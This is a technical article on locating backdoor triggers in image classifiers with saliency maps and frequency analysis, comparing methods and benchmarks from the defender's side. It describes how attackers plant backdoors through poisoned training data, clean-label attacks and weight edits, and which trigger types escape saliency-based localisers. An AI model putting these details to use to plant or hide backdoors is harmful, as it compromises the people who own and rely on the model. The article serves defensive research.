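# Locating backdoor triggers in images with saliency maps and frequency analysis

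## What is a backdoor trigger, and what does it mean to locate one?

An image classifier is a neural network that takes the pixels of a picture and returns a label, such as "stop sign" or "dog". Training on many labelled examples sets its weights, the numbers (often millions) that determine which label it returns. A backdoor is a hidden behaviour that an attacker has planted in the model and that a particular input pattern, the trigger, switches on. The model works as its owner expects on ordinary pictures, but on any image that contains the trigger (a triggered image), it returns a label the attacker chose (the target label), whatever the picture shows.

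Researchers first demonstrated backdoor attacks on neural networks in 2017, and some of the defensive work since then has tried to find the trigger, often with saliency maps or frequency analysis. A saliency map is a heatmap that scores each part of an image by its influence on the prediction. Frequency analysis describes an image by how quickly its brightness varies from place to place. Defenders use it to look for unusual energy or model sensitivity at particular rates of variation.

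In *Neural Cleanse* (2019), Wang, Yao and colleagues define a backdoor as causing unexpected behaviour if and only if its trigger is present, with one trigger sending pictures of many different classes to the same target label. They used this effect across classes to distinguish backdoors from adversarial examples, which are small alterations computed for one picture that make an untampered model err. The distinction has since blurred. *An Overview of Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Neural Networks and Possible Defences* (Guo, Tondi and Barni, 2021) describes "universal" adversarial perturbations that work across a whole set of pictures, and some backdoor attackers make a new trigger for every image. The remaining difference is that a backdoor requires someone to have altered the model.

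NIST (2025), the US standards institute, classifies backdoors as poisoning attacks, which target the training stage, and distinguishes them from poisoning that degrades a model on all inputs. The model's owner can detect general degradation from routine accuracy figures, but not a backdoor, because the owner's test images lack the trigger.

### How a backdoor gets into a model

The most studied route runs through the training data. The attacker adds the trigger to some training images and gives them the target label, and ordinary training then teaches the network that the trigger predicts that label. Wang and colleagues, in *Neural Cleanse*, write the addition of a trigger in a general form:

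x' = (1 − M)·x + M·Δ

Here x is the clean image, Δ the trigger pattern, M the mask and x' the triggered image, and multiplication is pixel by pixel. The mask has one value for each position, from 0 (keep the original pixel) to 1 (replace it with the pattern). Suppose a 32×32 image has a white 3×3 square in the bottom right corner as its trigger. Then M equals 1 at nine positions and 0 at the other 1,015, and Δ equals 255, full brightness, in all three colour channels at those nine. The formula gives x' = Δ inside the square, so those pixels turn white, and x' = x everywhere else, so less than 1% of the image changes. An intermediate mask value mixes the pattern with the original image. With M = 0.2, a pixel of brightness 100 under a white pattern becomes 0.8·100 + 0.2·255 = 131.

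Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017), in *BadNets*, showed that a backdoor can be hard to notice in normal use. They trained networks to read handwritten digits, with a single bright pixel in the corner as the trigger. The backdoored networks' error rate on clean digits was at most 0.17 percentage points higher than that of a network without a backdoor, and they gave the attacker's label on at least 99.91% of triggered digits. The researchers also trained a road-sign detector with a yellow square as the trigger. When they stuck a Post-it note on a stop sign near their office, the detector labeled it a speed-limit sign with 95% confidence. An attacker also doesn't need many poisoned images. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2017), in *Targeted Backdoor Attacks on Deep Learning Systems Using Data Poisoning*, added about 50 to a face-recognition training set of around 600,000, and the resulting network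 gave the target label to more than 90% of triggered images.

In what Guo and colleagues call a clean-label attack, the attacker alters only pictures that already belong to the target class and leaves their labels unchanged, so an inspector who compares pictures with labels finds no mistake. An attacker who can edit a finished model's weights can plant a backdoor there directly. *Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Computer Vision Domain* (Abbasi, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) reviews work in which flipping a single bit was enough. Such an attack puts no triggered images in the training set, so the defender can examine only the model and the pictures it receives in use.

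A backdoor can leave a recognisable trace inside the network. In the digit models, Gu and colleagues found first-layer filters devoted to the trigger. In a road-sign model, they found three groups of neurons in the last convolutional layer that became active only when the trigger was present. Concentrated responses like these are a reason to think that Grad-CAM, a saliency method that builds a coarse heatmap from a late layer, might help locate a trigger.

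### How triggers occupy an image

How a trigger is spread across an image matters more for locating it than how visible it is to the eye. Most of the triggers discussed below fall into five kinds.

- A small patch, as in *BadNets*, replaces a few pixels and leaves the rest alone. The mask is 1 inside the patch and 0 elsewhere.
- A faint pattern can lie over the whole image. Chen and colleagues blended in a cartoon or random noise at a fixed ratio, which amounts to giving M the same small value at every pixel.
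- A slight warp moves existing pixels and adds no pattern. Nguyen and Tran (2021), in *WaNet*, got the target label on 99.55% of warped images from CIFAR-10, a standard set of 32×32 photographs in ten classes, and human inspectors misjudged 38.6% of warped images against 8.7% of patched ones.
- The pattern can differ for each image. Nguyen and Tran (2020), in *Input-Aware Dynamic Backdoor Attack*, trained a generator to produce such patterns, which succeeded on 99.32% of CIFAR-10 images, yet when they put one image's pattern on another, the model still gave the correct label 88.16% of the time.
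- A change to frequency coefficients alters the weights of the cosine patterns that add up to the image under the discrete cosine transform (DCT). Wang, Yao and colleagues (2021), in *Backdoor Attack through Frequency Domain* (a different group from the one behind *Neural Cleanse*), reached 98.78% success on average with a trigger that was nearly invisible in pixels.

Only the patch reliably gives a defender a small region to find. The blended pattern fits the mask formula, but its mask covers the whole picture. The warp does not fit the formula because no Δ exists independently of the picture. Subtracting the original from the warped copy leaves a residue that changes with the picture and is strongest near edges, and a defender rarely has the original to subtract.

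Triggers that differ from image to image are hard to confirm once located. Nguyen and Tran pointed out in 2020 that many defences of the time checked a suspected trigger by pasting it onto clean images and seeing whether the model returned the target label. A real trigger that works on only one image will fail that check. In 2025, Abbasi and colleagues still judged many classical tools effective against reusable patches but weak against triggers tailored to the input.

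### Detection, localisation and purification

Detection is deciding whether an image or a model is compromised. Localisation is finding the pixels or frequencies that carry the trigger. Purification is altering an image so that its trigger no longer works, which is different from repairing the model by pruning or retraining it. A defence can combine all three by locating a patch, covering it, and checking whether the label changes, but each can also be done alone.

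STRIP, a defence from 2019, overlays other pictures on a suspect image and flags it if the predicted label stays unusually constant. This can detect a trigger but doesn't locate it. A defender can also filter every incoming image without first checking for a trigger, but Guo and colleagues note that the filtering must then be gentle enough to preserve accuracy on clean images. A saliency map normally has a hottest region even on a clean image, so a hot region is not evidence of a backdoor until something else confirms it.

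A trigger can be located in space, as a mask of pixels that estimates M, or in frequency, as a band or a set of coefficients. The trigger in *Low-Frequency Black-Box Backdoor Attack via Evolutionary Algorithm* (2024) consists of a set of perturbations and the set of frequency bands that contain them. The bands correspond roughly to M and the perturbations to Δ.

A trigger confined to a few pixels usually spreads across many frequencies, and vice versa. A white 3×3 square changes only nine pixels but a wide range of DCT coefficients, while changing a few coefficients slightly shifts pixels across the whole image. So the best domain for detecting a trigger may not be the one in which the attacker built it. *A Dual Stealthy Backdoor* (2023) notes that many triggers built in pixels are invisible to the eye but easy to detect in the frequency domain, because their designers did not take it into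 account. Most of the energy in natural images lies at low frequencies, as *Rethinking the Backdoor Attacks' Triggers* (2021) observes, so an excess at higher frequencies stands out.

The true location of a trigger can also be unclear. *Neural Cleanse* searches a model for the smallest pattern that sends all pictures to a given label, and Wang and colleagues warn that the result may be smaller than the attacker's trigger or look different from it. A network trained on the white square might respond mainly to one of its corners. A method that marks only that corner has found what the model reacts to but missed most of what the attacker added. Whether this counts as success depends on the defender's purpose, since covering the corner might be enough to purify the image, but the corner alone would be a poor reconstruction of the trigger.

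### What the defender has to work with

Guo and colleagues distinguish two situations. If an untrusted contractor trained the model, the buyer can inspect only the finished model. If the attacker only slipped images into data that an honest team collected, that team can also inspect the training set.

Defenders also differ in their access to the model. A defender with the weights (white-box access) can compute gradients and read the activity of internal layers, both of which Grad-CAM requires. A defender with only the outputs (black-box access) has to alter the input and see how the predicted label changes. Examining the frequency content of a single image requires no model, but measuring how sensitive a model is to each frequency requires at least its outputs.

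Most defences also need some clean images. *Neural Cleanse*, for instance, assumes the defender has a set of correctly labelled images, which it uses both to search for a trigger and to check that a repair has not damaged normal performance. Triggered images are harder to get. Before an attack, the defender may have none and can only look for the trigger through the model. During an attack, triggered images arrive mixed in with ordinary inputs.

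### How to measure success

The attack success rate is the share of triggered images that receive the target label. Guo and colleagues leave out images whose true class is already the target. Without this exclusion, a perfectly accurate model with no backdoor would score 10% on a test set of ten equal classes. Clean accuracy is the share of untriggered test images that receive their correct label. A successful attacker keeps clean accuracy close to that of a model with no backdoor. Purification should bring the attack success rate close to zero without changing clean accuracy much.

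For detection, the true positive rate is the share of triggered images (or backdoored models) that the detector flags, and the false positive rate is the share of clean ones that it flags. Triggered images are likely to be rare, so even a modest false positive rate can produce more false alarms than correct ones. If 20 of 10,000 incoming images are triggered, a detector with a true positive rate of 95% and a false positive rate of 5% flags 19 triggered images and 499 clean ones.

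Intersection over union (IoU) measures localisation by dividing the area that the found and true regions share by the total area they cover. A score of 1 is a perfect match and 0 means no overlap. If the true region is the 3×3 square and the found region is a 5×5 box around it, the IoU is 9/25, or 0.36. A 3×3 box that is off by one pixel both across and down shares four pixels out of 14, for an IoU of 0.29. A hot zone that fills a quarter of the 32×32 image scores 9/256, about 0.04, even though it contains the whole trigger. A coarse heatmap can therefore be expected to score low on a tiny patch, even when it points to the right corner.

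The same ratio can compare sets of coefficients. If the attacker changed two and the defender marks eight, including both, the IoU is 0.25. But if the trigger is a pattern blended over the entire image, the true region is every pixel, so a map that marks the whole image scores a perfect 1 while giving the defender no information.

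## How does a gradient become a map of where the trigger is?

A gradient measures how much a model's output would change if one of its inputs changed slightly. Training uses gradients with respect to the weights to decide how to adjust them. To make a saliency map, a defender keeps the weights fixed and computes the gradient with respect to the pixels. Backpropagation computes both kinds of gradient, starting at the output and working backwards through the layers.

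### The plain gradient

Let f_y(x) be the model's score for label y on an image x. If the model were linear, f_y(x) = w·x + b, the weights w would already be a saliency map. A pixel with a weight of 0.03 would raise the score by 0.3 whenever its brightness went up by 10. A deep network is far from linear, but for a small enough change δ it behaves almost as if it were:

f_y(x + δ) ≈ f_y(x) + Σᵢ gᵢ·δᵢ, where gᵢ = ∂f_y/∂xᵢ

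This is the first-order Taylor approximation, with the gradient g serving as the weights. Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, turned g into a map by taking its absolute value at each pixel or, in colour images, the largest absolute value across the three channels. Gradients of 0.01, −0.05 and 0.02 for red, green and blue give that pixel a saliency of 0.05. One backward pass produces the map at the full resolution of the image.

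For a suspect image, the defender explains the label the model returned, which for a triggered image is the target label. It also matters whether f_y is the raw score or the probability. The final softmax step converts raw scores into probabilities that add up to 1, so a pixel can raise the probability of the target label just by lowering the score for "dog". *NeuronInspect* (Huang, Alzantot and Srivastava, 2019), a backdoor detector built on saliency maps, removes the softmax for this reason.

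### Guided backpropagation

Plain gradient maps tend to be noisy. Springenberg, Dosovitskiy and colleagues (2014), in *Striving for Simplicity*, produced sharper ones by changing how the backward signal passes through a ReLU, the operation that keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero. In ordinary backpropagation, the signal R passes wherever the ReLU's forward input was positive. Guided backpropagation also requires the signal itself to be positive:

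R_in = R_out if input > 0 and R_out > 0; otherwise R_in = 0

Suppose three ReLUs have forward inputs of 2, −1 and 3, and receive backward signals of 0.5, 0.7 and −0.4. The plain gradient passes on 0.5, 0 and −0.4, while guided backpropagation passes on 0.5, 0 and 0. Guided backpropagation drops the −0.4 because that neuron's activity lowers the label's score, so the remaining signal is evidence for the label.

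A guided backpropagation map is no longer a true gradient, as Springenberg and colleagues acknowledge, and the Taylor approximation doesn't apply to it. The map can also stay nearly the same whichever label it is computed for. In *Grad-CAM*, Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016) made guided backpropagation maps for "cat" and "dog" from one photograph of both animals, and the two maps were almost identical. On a triggered photograph of a dog, such a map might outline the dog as strongly as the trigger, even when the defender computes it for the target label.

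### Saturation and integrated gradients

Both methods fail where the score has levelled off. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) illustrates this with a one-input network, f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x). The output climbs from 0 at x = 0 to 1 at x = 1 and then stays at 1. At x = 2 the gradient is zero, although x is responsible for the entire output.

If x is the brightness of a trigger and the model already responds fully at half brightness, slightly dimming a fully bright trigger doesn't change the response, so the plain gradient there is zero. A backdoor that works almost every time could well operate in this flat region.

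Integrated gradients avoid the problem by averaging the gradient along a straight path from a neutral baseline image x⁰, usually all black, to the image x:

IGᵢ = (xᵢ − x⁰ᵢ) · ∫₀¹ ∂f_y(x⁰ + α(x − x⁰))/∂xᵢ dα

In the example, the baseline is 0 and the input is 2. The gradient is 1 along the first half of the path and 0 along the second, so its average is 0.5, and the attribution is 2 × 0.5 = 1. This equals the change in output because the attributions of all the pixels always add up to f_y(x) − f_y(x⁰). The defender approximates the integral with a sum over evenly spaced points. Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 points usually brought the total within 5% of this difference, and they recommend checking the total and adding points if it is off.

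The choice of baseline can also hide a trigger. The factor (xᵢ − x⁰ᵢ) is zero wherever the image matches the baseline, so with a black baseline, a black patch scores zero at every pixel, however heavily the model relies on it. A defender who doesn't know the trigger's colour is therefore better off trying more than one baseline. Sundararajan and colleagues also mention random noise as an option, since it, like a black image, contains no object.

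### Grad-CAM

Grad-CAM stops the backward pass at a late convolutional layer instead of following it down to the pixels. Such a layer produces a stack of feature maps A_k, small grids that record how strongly each of its filters responded at each position. Selvaraju and colleagues chose the last convolutional layer because its filters respond to meaningful parts of objects and still preserve position, which the fully connected layers after it lose. The method has two steps:

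α_k = (1/Z) Σᵢⱼ ∂f_y/∂A_k,ᵢⱼ

map = ReLU(Σ_k α_k·A_k)

Here Z is the number of cells in a feature map, so α_k is the mean gradient over A_k. It estimates how much filter k matters for label y. The second step adds up the feature maps, weighted by α_k, and sets negative cells to zero because they are more likely to belong to other labels.

Suppose the layer has two feature maps of 2×2 cells:

A₁ = [[0, 0], [0, 4]] and A₂ = [[3, 1], [0, 0]]

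Let A₁ come from a filter that responds to the trigger, like the ones Gu and colleagues found in their road-sign model, and A₂ from a filter that responds to a dog's head. For the target label, let α₁ = 0.5 and α₂ = −0.2. The weighted sum is [[−0.6, −0.2], [0, 2]], and the ReLU turns it into [[0, 0], [0, 2]], which marks the bottom-right cell. If the defender computes the map for "dog" instead, the weights might be α₁ = −0.3 and α₂ = 0.6. The map is then [[1.8, 0.6], [0, 0]], which no longer marks the trigger, because Grad-CAM depends on the label, unlike guided backpropagation.

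The averaging in the first step, however, loses spatial information. The weight α_k is one number for the whole feature map, so the position of a hot cell depends only on where the filter responded. If a filter responds to yellow squares and the picture contains a yellow trigger and a yellow road sign, both places get the same weight, even if only one of them affects the label.

Selvaraju and colleagues also multiplied the enlarged Grad-CAM map, pixel by pixel, with the guided backpropagation map. The result, Guided Grad-CAM, combines the fine detail of guided backpropagation with Grad-CAM's dependence on the label. It can only mark pixels that both maps mark, so it misses any trigger that either method misses.

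### Why a trigger should dominate the map, and when it need not

A trigger has to produce the target label on any background. Suppose, as a simplification, that scores are sums of contributions from the pixels, and that an object typically gives its own label a lead of 8 points over the target label. A trigger that works on every picture must then shift the balance by more than 8 points towards the target label, and we wouldn't expect anything else in the picture to do that. Chou, Tramèr and Pellegrino (2018) rely on this argument in *SentiNet*, a defence that cuts out suspect regions and tests them on other images. They reason that an attack that fits in a small area and works on many images needs features that strongly affect the model on all of them. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026), from a US research programme on backdoored models, supports this expectation,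 reporting that attribution maps of such models often show abnormal importance in the trigger region.

Saliency maps do not always single out the trigger. In *What Do You See?*, Lin, Lee and Celik (2020) tested saliency methods on triggers whose locations were known. One of their backdoored models labelled a photograph of a harvester as "tench", a fish, because of a yellow square in the corner, but the saliency map highlighted the hay. In a face-recognition model, Chou and colleagues saw a Grad-CAM heatmap that covered both the trigger and the person's face, perhaps because every label in such a model is a face and the person's real features may add to the target label's score.

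The argument also assumes that the attacker wants the trigger to work nearly every time. A trigger that only has to work some of the time doesn't need to outweigh everything else in the image. *Low-ASR Backdoors* (2026) compared the saliency maps of models with high and deliberately reduced attack success rates. The response around the trigger was strong in the high-success model and weaker but still visible in the low-success model.

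A trigger can also decide the label without standing out at any one place. If the 8 points from the earlier example came from a 20×20 patch, each of its 400 pixels would contribute 0.02 points on average. If the attacker instead blended a pattern over all 50,176 pixels of a 224×224 image, the average would fall to 0.00016. A dog that covers 10,000 pixels and adds 3 points to the target label contributes 0.0003 per pixel, so the map would be brighter on the dog than on the trigger, even though the trigger decided the label. Abbasi and colleagues list blended, distributed and transformation-based triggers among those that often get past saliency-based localisers.

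The type of model also matters. *Backdoor Cleaning without External Guidance in MLLM Fine-tuning* (2025) argues that saliency based on feature maps works on conventional vision models but carries over poorly to multimodal language models, which process text and images together, because their architecture is so different. It instead uses attention weights, which determine how such a model combines information from different parts of its input. However, Sundararajan and colleagues warned in 2017, when discussing recurrent language networks, that an input can also affect the output by routes that bypass the attention weights, so these weights are an incomplete measure of influence.

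### What a coarse map costs

Grad-CAM's map has only as many cells as the layer it comes from. Selvaraju and colleagues obtained 14×14 cells for the older networks VGG and AlexNet. Other networks give 7×7 cells, each covering a 32×32-pixel block of a 224×224 image.

Suppose a 20×20 trigger lies wholly inside one cell, and the map marks only that cell. Even in this best case, the IoU is about 0.39, because the trigger covers 400 of the cell's 1,024 pixels. If the trigger moves a few pixels so that it straddles the corner where four cells meet, a map that marks all four covers 4,096 pixels. The IoU drops to about 0.10, even though the map is no less accurate about what drove the prediction.

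With a larger trigger, IoU can be higher for an answer that is less useful to a defender who wants to cover the trigger. A 40×40 trigger has 1,600 pixels and always touches at least four cells. If it touches exactly four, marking them all covers the trigger and gives an IoU of 1,600/4,096, again 0.39. Marking only one cell that lies entirely inside the trigger gives 1,024/1,600, or 0.64, but leaves 36% of the trigger exposed.

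These figures treat each cell as a solid block. Real heatmaps are smoother because software usually enlarges the grid to the image's size by interpolation. The outline of the marked region then depends on the threshold chosen.

### From heatmap to mask

A heatmap gives every pixel a score, but covering a trigger or calculating an IoU requires deciding whether each pixel belongs to the trigger. The common solution is to keep every pixel whose score exceeds some fraction of the map's maximum.

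To see how much this fraction matters, take a 7×7 map with a single hot cell, away from the image's edge, and a 20×20 trigger at the centre of that cell. Bilinear interpolation makes the heat fade from the cell's centre and reach zero at the centres of the neighbouring cells, 32 pixels away. The approximate results are:

| Threshold (share of maximum) | Pixels marked | Share of trigger covered | IoU |
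|---|---|---|---|
| 15% | 2,320 | 100% | 0.17 |
| 50% | 630 | 99% | 0.63 |
| 80% | 90 | 22% | 0.22 |

All three rows use the same heatmap. The 50% row has a higher IoU than the solid block's 0.39 because interpolation trimmed the block's edges and the trigger happens to sit right under the peak. A defender can't tune the threshold this way on a real suspect image, since computing the IoU requires knowing where the trigger is.

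Selvaraju and colleagues used a 15% threshold to find ordinary objects and drew a box around the largest connected region. Chou and colleagues used the same threshold to find triggers. A threshold this low makes sense if the aim is to be sure of covering the whole trigger, but it will lower the IoU.

Simonyan and colleagues selected pixels by rank instead of by saliency value. They used the top 5% as a sample of the object's colours and let a segmentation algorithm extend the region to similar pixels, because a saliency map may highlight only the most distinctive part of an object. This could recover a whole sticker when the map highlights only its edge. But a defender who used the top 5% directly as a mask would mark about 2,500 pixels of any 224×224 image, so the IoU for a 20×20 trigger could not exceed 0.16.

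Lin and colleagues ran an edge detector over each heatmap and drew the smallest rectangle that enclosed all the edges. A stray speck that stretches a perfect 20×20 box to 120×120 lowers the IoU from 1 to 0.03. Lin and colleagues also note that the rectangle can't handle more than one trigger. An IoU score therefore depends on both the saliency method and the masking rule, so scores from studies that use different rules can't be compared directly.

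### Methods that only query the model

A defender with only black-box access can use occlusion. Zeiler and Fergus (2013), in *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, slid a grey square across a picture and recorded the probability of the correct label at each position. When the square hid a Pomeranian's face but not the ball beside it, the model's prediction changed to "tennis ball". With a triggered image, the defender would look for positions where the square sharply lowers the target label's score.

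The square's size and step determine what occlusion can find. On a 224-pixel image, a 32-pixel square that moves 16 pixels at a time has 13 positions in each direction, so the map takes 169 queries. Halving the step raises that to 625. A square smaller than the trigger never hides all of it, and even a larger one can miss part of it if the trigger falls between steps. Lin and colleagues blame these predefined positions for occlusion's poorer results on randomly placed triggers.

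LIME hides many regions at once. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin introduced it in *Why Should I Trust You?* (2016) as a way to explain any classifier from its predictions alone. For images it first divides the picture into superpixels, patches of similar neighbouring pixels. It then greys out random sets of them, queries the model on each altered picture, and fits a linear formula:

f_y ≈ b + Σⱼ wⱼ·zⱼ

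Here zⱼ is 1 if superpixel j is visible and 0 if it is grey. The fit counts altered pictures more heavily when they are closer to the original. The weight wⱼ becomes the saliency of the whole superpixel. *Explaining image classifiers by removing input features using generative models* (2019) used the default settings of 50 superpixels and 1,000 altered pictures.

LIME can only mark whole superpixels, so the segmentation determines which regions it can mark before the first query. *When Superpixels Fail on Documents* (2026) examines this dependence for scanned documents. With 50 superpixels on a 224×224 image, the average one has about 1,000 pixels, almost the same as a cell of a 7×7 Grad-CAM map, but superpixels follow the contours of the picture. A bright, uniform patch may therefore get its own superpixel, which lets LIME mark it exactly. A trigger that blends into its surroundings will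 probably share a superpixel with them, so LIME can't mark it separately.

Hiding regions in combination also helps when only part of a trigger is needed. Suppose either half of a trigger is enough to produce the target label. Hiding one half at a time with an occluding square never changes the output, so both halves score zero. LIME's random sets hide both halves about a quarter of the time, and if every altered picture counts equally, the fitted weights are 0.5 for each half. Integrated gradients give the same answer if the score is min(1, a + b), where a and b are the brightness of the halves on a scale from 0 to 1. Such redundancy occurs in practice. In one AlexNet model, Lin and colleagues restored nearly all of a small trigger's area to the original pixels, and the model still returned the wrong label. But LIME's advantage shrinks if it gives most of the weight to pictures with only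 a few grey patches. Sundararajan and colleagues noted more generally that nothing guarantees LIME's samples will leave the flat part of the function, where the output doesn't change.

Grey patches may also be unlike anything the model saw in training, so a score can drop because the picture looks strange, even if the hidden part didn't matter. The 2019 work on generative models addresses this by filling the gaps with synthesised background.

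Querying is also slow. Grad-CAM needs one forward pass and part of a backward pass. In tests on a cloud GPU in 2020, Lin and colleagues found that feature ablation, a relative of occlusion that alters groups of pixels together, took more than 75 seconds per image on VGG-16. Grad-CAM and occlusion also produce different maps. Across 2,510 ordinary photographs, Selvaraju and colleagues measured a rank correlation of 0.254 between the two, where 1 would mean that they order the parts of the image identically. Guided backpropagation's correlation with occlusion was lower, at 0.168. A defender who can run both kinds of method should therefore expect them to disagree fairly often about which region matters most.

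## How much of a known trigger do saliency maps cover?

When two saliency maps of an ordinary photograph disagree, there is usually no way to tell which is right, because nobody knows which pixels the model relied on. With a backdoored model, whoever planted the trigger knows which pixels carry it. If the model gives the target label with the trigger and the true label without it, those pixels changed the prediction. Researchers also use planted triggers to test methods other than saliency maps. *A Bayesian Information-Theoretic Approach to Data Attribution* (2026), for instance, uses them to check whether a method can find the training images behind a prediction.

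Lin and colleagues applied the idea to saliency maps on a large scale in 2020. They poisoned the training data of three convolutional networks (VGG-16, ResNet-50 and AlexNet) to produce 36 backdoored models that sort photographs into the 1,000 classes of ImageNet. Half of the models had one target label and a grey square as the trigger, with sides of 20, 40 or 60 pixels, placed either in the bottom right corner or at a random position. The other 18 models had eight target labels each, with 20-pixel triggers that differed in texture, colour or shape. None of the attacks was designed to mislead the saliency maps. The researchers took 100 test images, added the triggers and ran seven saliency methods on them.

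### Overlap and recovery

Lin and colleagues reduced each heatmap to one rectangle, as described above, and computed its IoU with the true trigger. They then replaced the pixels inside the rectangle with those from the original photograph and ran the model again. They call the share of images that regain their true label the recovering rate.

The AlexNet models labelled at most half of clean images correctly, yet some of their recovering rates reach 0.98. The rate presumably counts only images that the model got right before the researchers added the trigger.

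Averaging the published scores over the 18 models with one target label gives:

| Method | Mean IoU | Mean recovering rate |
|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | 0.46 | 0.74 |
| Guided backpropagation | 0.49 | 0.73 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.31 | 0.60 |
| Guided Grad-CAM | 0.51 | 0.74 |
| Occlusion | 0.37 | 0.58 |
| Feature ablation | 0.40 | 0.71 |
| LIME | 0.43 | 0.82 |

Individual results vary widely around the averages. On ResNet-50 with a 40-pixel corner trigger, Guided Grad-CAM reached an IoU of 0.80 and a recovering rate of 0.98. On AlexNet with a randomly placed 20-pixel trigger, it scored 0.08 and 0.36. The plain gradient improved with trigger size on AlexNet when the trigger was randomly placed, from an IoU of 0.57 at 20 pixels to 0.74 at 60. On VGG-16 with a corner trigger, it got worse as the trigger grew, falling from 0.54 to 0.27, and Lin and colleagues found that the map there marked only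 the trigger's edges. So a defender can't rely on the averages to choose a method for a particular network.

Two of the Grad-CAM results have almost the same IoU but very different recovering rates. On ResNet-50 with a 20×20 corner trigger, the IoU was 0.16 and the recovering rate was 1.00. On VGG-16 with a 40×40 corner trigger, the IoU was 0.17 and the recovering rate was 0.13. Lin and colleagues explain that the ResNet-50 rectangles covered the entire trigger, while the VGG-16 rectangles marked a small region inside it. From the IoU, we can estimate that a rectangle containing the 400-pixel ResNet-50 trigger has about 2,500 pixels (roughly 50×50). A rectangle inside the 1,600-pixel VGG-16 trigger has about 270 pixels (roughly 16×16), so restoring it leaves more than 80% of the trigger in place.

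The recovering rate has the opposite weakness to IoU, because it doesn't fall when a rectangle is too large. A rectangle around the whole photograph would restore every pixel and recover every image, but its IoU would be 0.008 for a 20-pixel trigger. Lin and colleagues' third score, the share of pixels that still differ from the original after restoration, has the same weakness as the recovering rate.

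The recovering rate also overstates what a defender could achieve, because Lin and colleagues had the original photograph and could restore exactly what the trigger had replaced. A defender has only the triggered image and must fill the gap with grey or invented background, which may itself disturb the prediction.

### Why LIME recovered the most images

LIME had the best recovering rate on 14 of the 18 models with eight target labels, where it averaged 0.97. Lin and colleagues attribute this to its accuracy on small triggers, and note that the region it highlighted often matched the trigger exactly. The IoU scores only partly support these claims. LIME's IoU was between 0.66 and 0.70 for corner triggers that differed in colour, but only 0.17 or 0.18 for those that differed in shape, even though its recovering rate on the latter was 1.00 on all three networks.

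An IoU of 0.18 with full recovery corresponds to a rectangle of about 2,200 pixels around a 400-pixel trigger. That would happen if the shape triggers shared superpixels with their surroundings, while the colour triggers more often had their own. Some of LIME's lead in recovery therefore probably comes from marking too much, which the recovery measure doesn't penalise but which would make a defender cover more of the image with grey than necessary.

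A few of these rates also rest on very little data. For shape triggers at random places, all seven recovering rates are multiples of 1/4 for VGG-16 and of 1/7 for ResNet-50, which suggests that only about four and seven images, respectively, counted towards them.

### Why leftover trigger pixels still work

A rectangle can also have a good IoU and still fail to recover the image. On VGG-16 with corner triggers that differed in texture, feature ablation had an IoU of 0.63 and a recovering rate of 0.49, while LIME had a lower IoU of 0.45 but recovered every image. The likely reason is that a small remaining part of the trigger can still cause the wrong label, as it did in the AlexNet model discussed earlier.

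Suppose each of the 400 pixels in a 20×20 trigger adds 0.1 points to the target label's score, and the object's own label starts with a lead of 8. The whole trigger adds 40 points, five times the number required to overcome that lead. A rectangle that covers three quarters of the trigger has an IoU of 0.75, but the remaining strip, 5 pixels wide, still adds 10 points, enough for the model to return the target label. The training set contains no pictures that combine part of the trigger with a correct label, so training does little to stop the network from responding to part of the trigger as it does to the whole.

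Lin and colleagues conclude that triggers are difficult to remove using saliency maps. The parts of a trigger left after attempted removal are another reason for a defender to prefer a low threshold.

### What a single rectangle cannot test

The rectangle suits few triggers other than a square sticker. If a trigger consists of two small squares in opposite corners of the image, the smallest rectangle around both is the whole image, so any heatmap with a speck in each of those corners gets a perfect IoU and recovering rate. The same happens with a pattern blended over the entire image. The results from the 36 models therefore don't measure how well saliency maps locate scattered or image-wide triggers. Lin and colleagues also computed these scores only on triggered images, so the scores don't show how often a map would highlight a suspicious corner of a clean image.

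Yang, Akhtar and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor-based Explainable AI Benchmark for High Fidelity Evaluation of Attribution Methods*, don't use a rectangle. They rank all pixels by saliency, restore a fixed share of the highest-ranked ones, and measure the remaining attack success rate. They also measure trigger recall, the share of the trigger's pixels that the restored set contains. If the restored set has as many pixels as the trigger, a map can't raise its recall by marking too much. For a 20×20 trigger, that means restoring the top 0.8% of a 224×224 image, and a set that includes 300 of the 400 trigger pixels scores 0.75. This method also works for scattered triggers, and the benchmark includes invisible triggers that differ from image to image. However, Yang and colleagues left out occlusion and LIME, which they consider unreliable and computationally demanding, so their benchmark can't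 check LIME's good results.

Casper, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools*, computed the pixel-by-pixel correlation between each saliency map and a mask of the true trigger, without using a threshold. Their triggers were 64-pixel pictures, such as a smiley or a strawberry, placed at random in 224×224 images. They blurred the triggers' borders so that the network couldn't simply learn to detect a sharp outline. They tested 16 saliency methods on a ResNet-50 and a VGG-19, with 100 images, and compared them with an edge detector, which marks sharp changes in brightness without using the model.

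Only occlusion consistently beat the edge detector. The plain gradient, LIME, feature ablation and two other methods beat it only slightly on average. This ranking conflicts with the one from 2020, where occlusion had an IoU of about 0.10 on VGG-16 and ResNet-50 for the most similar case, a 60-pixel trigger at a random location. The scoring may explain some of the difference, because an occlusion map with high values around the trigger and low values elsewhere can correlate well with the mask even if the rectangle drawn from it is far too large. Casper and colleagues also caution that occlusion is known to work poorly on small features and sets of features.

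### Would the map mark the trigger in any model?

The edge detector is a reason to doubt the good scores in the 2020 test. A grey square on a photograph has four sharp edges, so a saliency method that mostly traces edges would mark the square whether or not the model had a backdoor.

Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) had already found methods that behave this way in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*. They first replaced a trained network's weights with random numbers, one layer after another from the output backwards, and recomputed the map each time, because a map that depends on what the network has learned should change. In a second test, they shuffled the training labels, trained a network until it had memorised more than 95% of them, and compared its maps with those of a network trained on the real labels.

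The plain gradient and Grad-CAM passed both tests. Guided backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM failed, and in the first test their maps did not change however many layers the researchers randomised. Integrated gradients gave a mixed result. After randomisation, the signs of the scores no longer matched the original map. But the method multiplies the gradient by the image, so the outline of the bird in the test photograph was still visible, and someone judging the map only by eye could have taken it for a valid explanation.

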